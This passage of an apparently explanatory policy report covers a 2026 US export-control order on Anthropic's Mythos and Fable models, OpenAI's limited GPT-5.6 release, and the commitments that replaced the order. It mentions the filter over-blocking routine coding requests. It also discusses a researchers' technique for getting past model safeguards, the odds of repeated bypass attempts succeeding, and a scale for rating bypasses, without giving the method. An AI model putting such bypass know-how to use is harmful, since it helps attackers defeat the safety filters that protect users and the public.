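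Security executives protested within two days. More than 80 people signed an open letter by Reuters' count, and more than 100 by the Associated Press'. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports their argument that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese models were only months behind, so taking the models away would hurt defenders more than attackers. Anthropic itself, however, still describes Mythos 5 as better at this work than any other model. The security researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic, remarking in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that a company which describes its product as a munition in every press release should expect a government to believe it.

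The order also distanced the United States from its allies. Swire pointed out that American banks depend on European ones, so weaker defences in Europe make American banks less safe. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, found it absurd to sell advanced chips to China while denying Britain the best models. He told Axios that the order had undercut the government's own programme for exporting American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

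Anthropic's dispute with the administration makes the order harder to interpret. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein reported that officials had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether other models had the same ability and whether his department had tested all the models against one standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

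### GPT-5.6 and the approved partners

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 offers a partial comparison. After showing officials what the new models could do, OpenAI released them first to a few partners at the government's request, and told the government who the partners were. The limited release began on 26 June, the day Lutnick loosened the controls on Mythos 5. OpenAI called it a "short-term step" while the two sides worked out a repeatable process.

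The government also acted on a second company's model, which counts against the view that it cared only about punishing Anthropic. But it treated OpenAI more gently, making a request instead of issuing an order. The cases also differ because OpenAI agreed, while Anthropic had refused by the government's account, and because GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale. With so many differences, the two cases cannot show how much the government's quarrel with Anthropic mattered.

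The restrictions on GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 illustrate two ways of combining capability with identity. Concern about GPT-5.6's capabilities led to a short list of approved organisations, while everyone else had to wait for access they had never had. For Fable 5, the same kind of concern led to a rule based on nationality, and customers such as Legion lost a product they had already built on. By the end of June the government had moved Mythos 5 to an approved list as well, and had exempted the foreign employees of the organisations on it. Without that exemption, a company's security team could hardly have worked with the model.

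### The commitments that replaced the order

Lutnick's letter of 30 June mentions three commitments by Anthropic. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists them as finding and fixing security risks, working with the government on standards for releases, and reporting malicious activity. Anthropic's announcement describes the commitments more specifically.

| Commitment | Where it appears | Kind of measure |
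|---|---|---|
| A new filter against the reported technique | Anthropic | Capability; it applies to every user |
| Early government testing of models that advance abilities relevant to national security | Anthropic | Capability |
| Prompt warnings about serious ways past the safeguards | Anthropic | Capability |
| Reports of malicious activity | Both | Actor; they concern what particular users do |
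| Finding and fixing security risks | Commerce | Could be either |
| Standards for future releases | Both | Could be either until someone writes them |
| Staff and computing power for joint research | Anthropic | Neither |

None of these depends on nationality. The government began with a purely actor-based rule and accepted mostly capability-based measures in its place, which suggests that it had been worried about capability.

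The filter is the only commitment whose effect anyone has measured. Anthropic reports that it blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker. If what gets through were useful, a 99% block rate would offer less protection than it seems to. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, though that many attempts might attract Anthropic's attention. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the center thought that of the old safeguards, the case for the order looks even weaker.

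The new filter inconveniences programmers by raising more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set its filters to block some requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. A blocked user gets an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8 instead, which is a far smaller inconvenience than losing Fable 5 altogether.

Anthropic is also drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a bypass is. It would score how far the technique takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill and effort it requires, and how easily someone could learn of it. If officials and Anthropic had shared such a scale on 12 June, they could have debated the severity of the bypass using the same four measures.

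The first score measures uplift over existing tools, including other companies' models. That makes sense for deciding what to fix first, since blocking help that anyone can download prevents little harm. But Stelling and colleagues' warning about measuring risk against competitors also applies to this score.

These promises bind only Anthropic, and Lutnick kept the right to reinstate the licence requirement if the company broke them or "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for reinstating it and offered no hearing or appeal. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and had not needed to. When asked what would make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme, he said that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit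 the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026).
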